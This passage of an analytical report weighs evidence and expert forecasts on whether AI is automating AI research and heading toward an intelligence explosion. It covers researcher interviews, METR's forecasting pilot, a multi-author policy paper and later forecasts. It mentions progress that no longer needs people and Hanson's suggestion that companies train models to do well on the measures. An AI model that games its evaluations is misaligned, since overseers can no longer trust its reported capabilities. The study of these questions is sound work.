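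The newest polls don't clearly confirm this. Reported productivity at Anthropic doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October 2026. If the index rose by seven points in between, which is about three months of progress at nearly twice Epoch AI's usual rate, productivity grew by about 10 per cent per point. That is barely above the earlier average and well below the 15 per cent threshold. If the two models were less than about four and a half points apart, however, the feedback would be above the threshold.

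AI companies could narrow this range considerably. For each new model, they could publish its score and an uplift measurement made with the same method every time. This would replace the 16-point average with a current value. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the labs and how the labs divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running agents. McCandlish has said that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing.

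## What researchers and forecasters expect

Anthropic's records fit both a one-off gain and the start of self-sustaining acceleration, so forecasts depend heavily on judgement. In November 2026, some well-informed people expected AI to take over AI research within about a year, while others doubted that progress had sped up.

### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers found seven through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations.

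Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed some doubt that technical limits would allow explosive growth, so at least 11 held both views. The study includes no count of how many expected self-reinforcing progress, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

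Participants named compute most often as a limit, in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student argued that AI would struggle with this because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test that abandoned their most ambitious ideas had much the same weakness.

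Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said raising the subject could make a person look like a crackpot. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change.

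Differences in wording make the answers hard to interpret. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, which leads to exponential growth and, past a certain point, doesn't need people. But exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so people who expected a constant pace and people who expected a rising one could both accept parts of the definition. The sample was not random, and one author developed most of the categories for the answers, which no second person checked.

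Some participants named milestones that make their views easier to test. One company researcher guessed that AI would handle 40-hour tasks after task length doubled about five more times, which would be in spring 2027 if each doubling took four months. METR measured at least 16 hours in spring 2026, ahead of that schedule. The doctoral student was waiting for an AI system to invent a new approach to post-training and show that it works on a 30-billion-parameter model, and expected this within a year or two. None of the 18 models that Prime Intellect tested in August 2026 found a fundamentally new method, even for a small model.

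### A threefold acceleration before 2029

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on forecasting AI and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast.

The question measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing, and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants had to say whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If computing grew 4.5-fold a year over those six years and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, effective compute would have to grow six-million-fold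 in two years.

The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. Both groups thought growth in physical computing was unlikely to speed up much, and that post-training was the most likely source of faster progress.

METR also asked what would change the forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose to 18 per cent, but the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5 per cent. One possible reason both stayed low is that even if AI did excellent project work, other human tasks would remain bottlenecks, as in Benjamin Jones's model. The experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not only if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even then.

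The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Superforecasters were split on whether it would, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent extreme effects.

With eight experts, one or two people can shift a median noticeably. Only five of the eight had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. Some participants also seem to have understood the definitions differently, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

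### How the pilot's assumptions have fared

Many participants expected AI to match people on day-long research tasks by 2027, and METR's time horizons suggest that expectation was reasonable. METR's finding that training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration also fits what both groups expected. The condition about month-long, open-ended projects does not seem to have been met, given how badly agents did in Kirgis and colleagues' test.

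Whether progress is near the threefold mark depends on the baseline. Anthropic's pace since October 2025 is 1.9 times its pace over the previous year and a half. If AI had been improving at that earlier pace since 2018, progress would be well short of the mark. But Epoch AI found that its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, which would make Anthropic's recent pace about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024 (1.9 times 1.9). This comparison is rough because it mixes two versions of the index and treats points as a measure of effective compute. The faster pace would also have to last for two years, and METR's evidence covers one year at one company.

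METR wanted to explore the disagreement before running a larger survey, but no one appears to have repeated the pilot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the closest substitute, a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, so the forecasting error is less dramatic than it sounds.

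The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 round of forecasts. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In the pilot, by contrast, the experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050.

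### What 22 authors could agree on

In a policy paper, Chan and 21 colleagues considered what might stop automated research from causing an intelligence explosion. The colleagues include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

| Possible obstacle | Their judgement | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Probably would not prevent an explosion | Whether limited data and simple models are a good guide |
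| Compute for experiments | Mixed evidence | Whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs |
| Data | Depends on the field | How far AI can learn from its own checked attempts |
| Hard-to-automate tasks | Need not prevent one if automation is fast enough | Which tasks will stay hard |
| Slow processes such as training runs | No direct evidence | How far labs can get by improving existing models |

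They do not say which obstacle is most likely to limit progress, but the table shows more confidence about diminishing returns than about compute or training time. They expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. This shortage may affect AI research less than a field such as biology, because AI agents can test a change and learn from the result. Biology needs feedback from the real world, which is slower and more expensive to get.

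Overall, they conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits the evidence, but they don't estimate how likely an explosion is. They also say that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. If the time horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches about 1,700 hours by mid-2028, or ten months of full-time work. But the time horizon covers tasks with clear measures of success, and models fail half of the tasks at that length.

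The paper is valuable because company staff and independent academics both accepted its wording. It does little to confirm the research it cites, because some of its authors did that research. Davidson and Eth wrote the Forethought report, and Davidson and Korinek worked on the model behind the judgement about hard-to-automate tasks. People who thought an explosion was impossible would also have been unlikely to sign.

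### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's findings in November 2026 led several forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues, including Daniel Kokotajlo, now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and warns against treating that outcome as the default.

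Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a different reason to expect rapid progress, summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went very quickly from useless to superhuman, because both reward working persistently through many easy improvements.

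METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of those obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

Ramez Naam expects slower progress because agents still automate only short pieces of research and each advance should need much more money and computing power. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he added in November that data from OpenAI and Google show agents doing much worse on real work than on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

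Noahpinion also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last and estimate that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but r could still be above 1.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson questions the reported acceleration. He notes that others read it as a one-time jump, or as the result of companies training their models to do well on the measures. He also doubts that rapid gains in mathematics and coding would carry over to most other jobs.

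Much of the disagreement between Cotra and the people Hanson describes is about what happens after the first jump. If Anthropic's pace stays at 1.9 times the old one, the next two years will bring 3.8 years of progress at the old pace, compared with roughly 10.5 years if the pace is multiplied by 1.9 again in each of those years.

Many people who use AI at work expect its benefits to grow more slowly. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, an increase of 25 per cent in a year, compared with 54 per cent the year before.

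### How far to trust these forecasts

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider annual economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their forecast and Lifland's could both be right, because AI could take over AI research long before it transforms the economy. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists continue to disagree because they start from different beliefs.

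Commercial interests are another reason for care. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its report, and rapid progress makes an AI company more attractive to investors. But Anthropic's chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down. Independent forecasters have fewer such interests but usually less information. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone don't clearly show an acceleration, so outsiders had some reason to doubt it.

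METR's investigators had access to unpublished data, but they write in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasts that followed are not independent of one another. Lifland and his colleagues called METR's report their most important single source, and Cotra relied on it too. If the report's estimate of 1.9 is too high, these forecasts will all have moved too far.

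Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was probably not yet helping researchers enough for a large acceleration. Cotra's forecast has changed a great deal. Her 2020 report gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

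The clearest overestimate was of how much AI would help with practical work. Before METR's 2025 trial with software developers, experts predicted that AI would cut the time tasks took by 38 to 39 per cent, according to METR's summary on 3Blue1Brown, but the developers were slower with it. These few cases suggest that people underestimate how fast benchmark scores rise and overestimate how soon this helps with real work. Comparisons with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, show a similar split. The AI Futures Project says that, by METR's estimate, AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that progress on real tasks at OpenAI is far behind it.

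Accurate short-term forecasts may not show whose long-term view is right. Epoch AI reports that in a survey about AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. They could agree on next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing about what would follow. Naam and Lifland now disagree about a nearer-term question, because a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would have to complete long, real research projects. OpenAI's data could show whether AI is completing such projects, if the company keeps publishing it.
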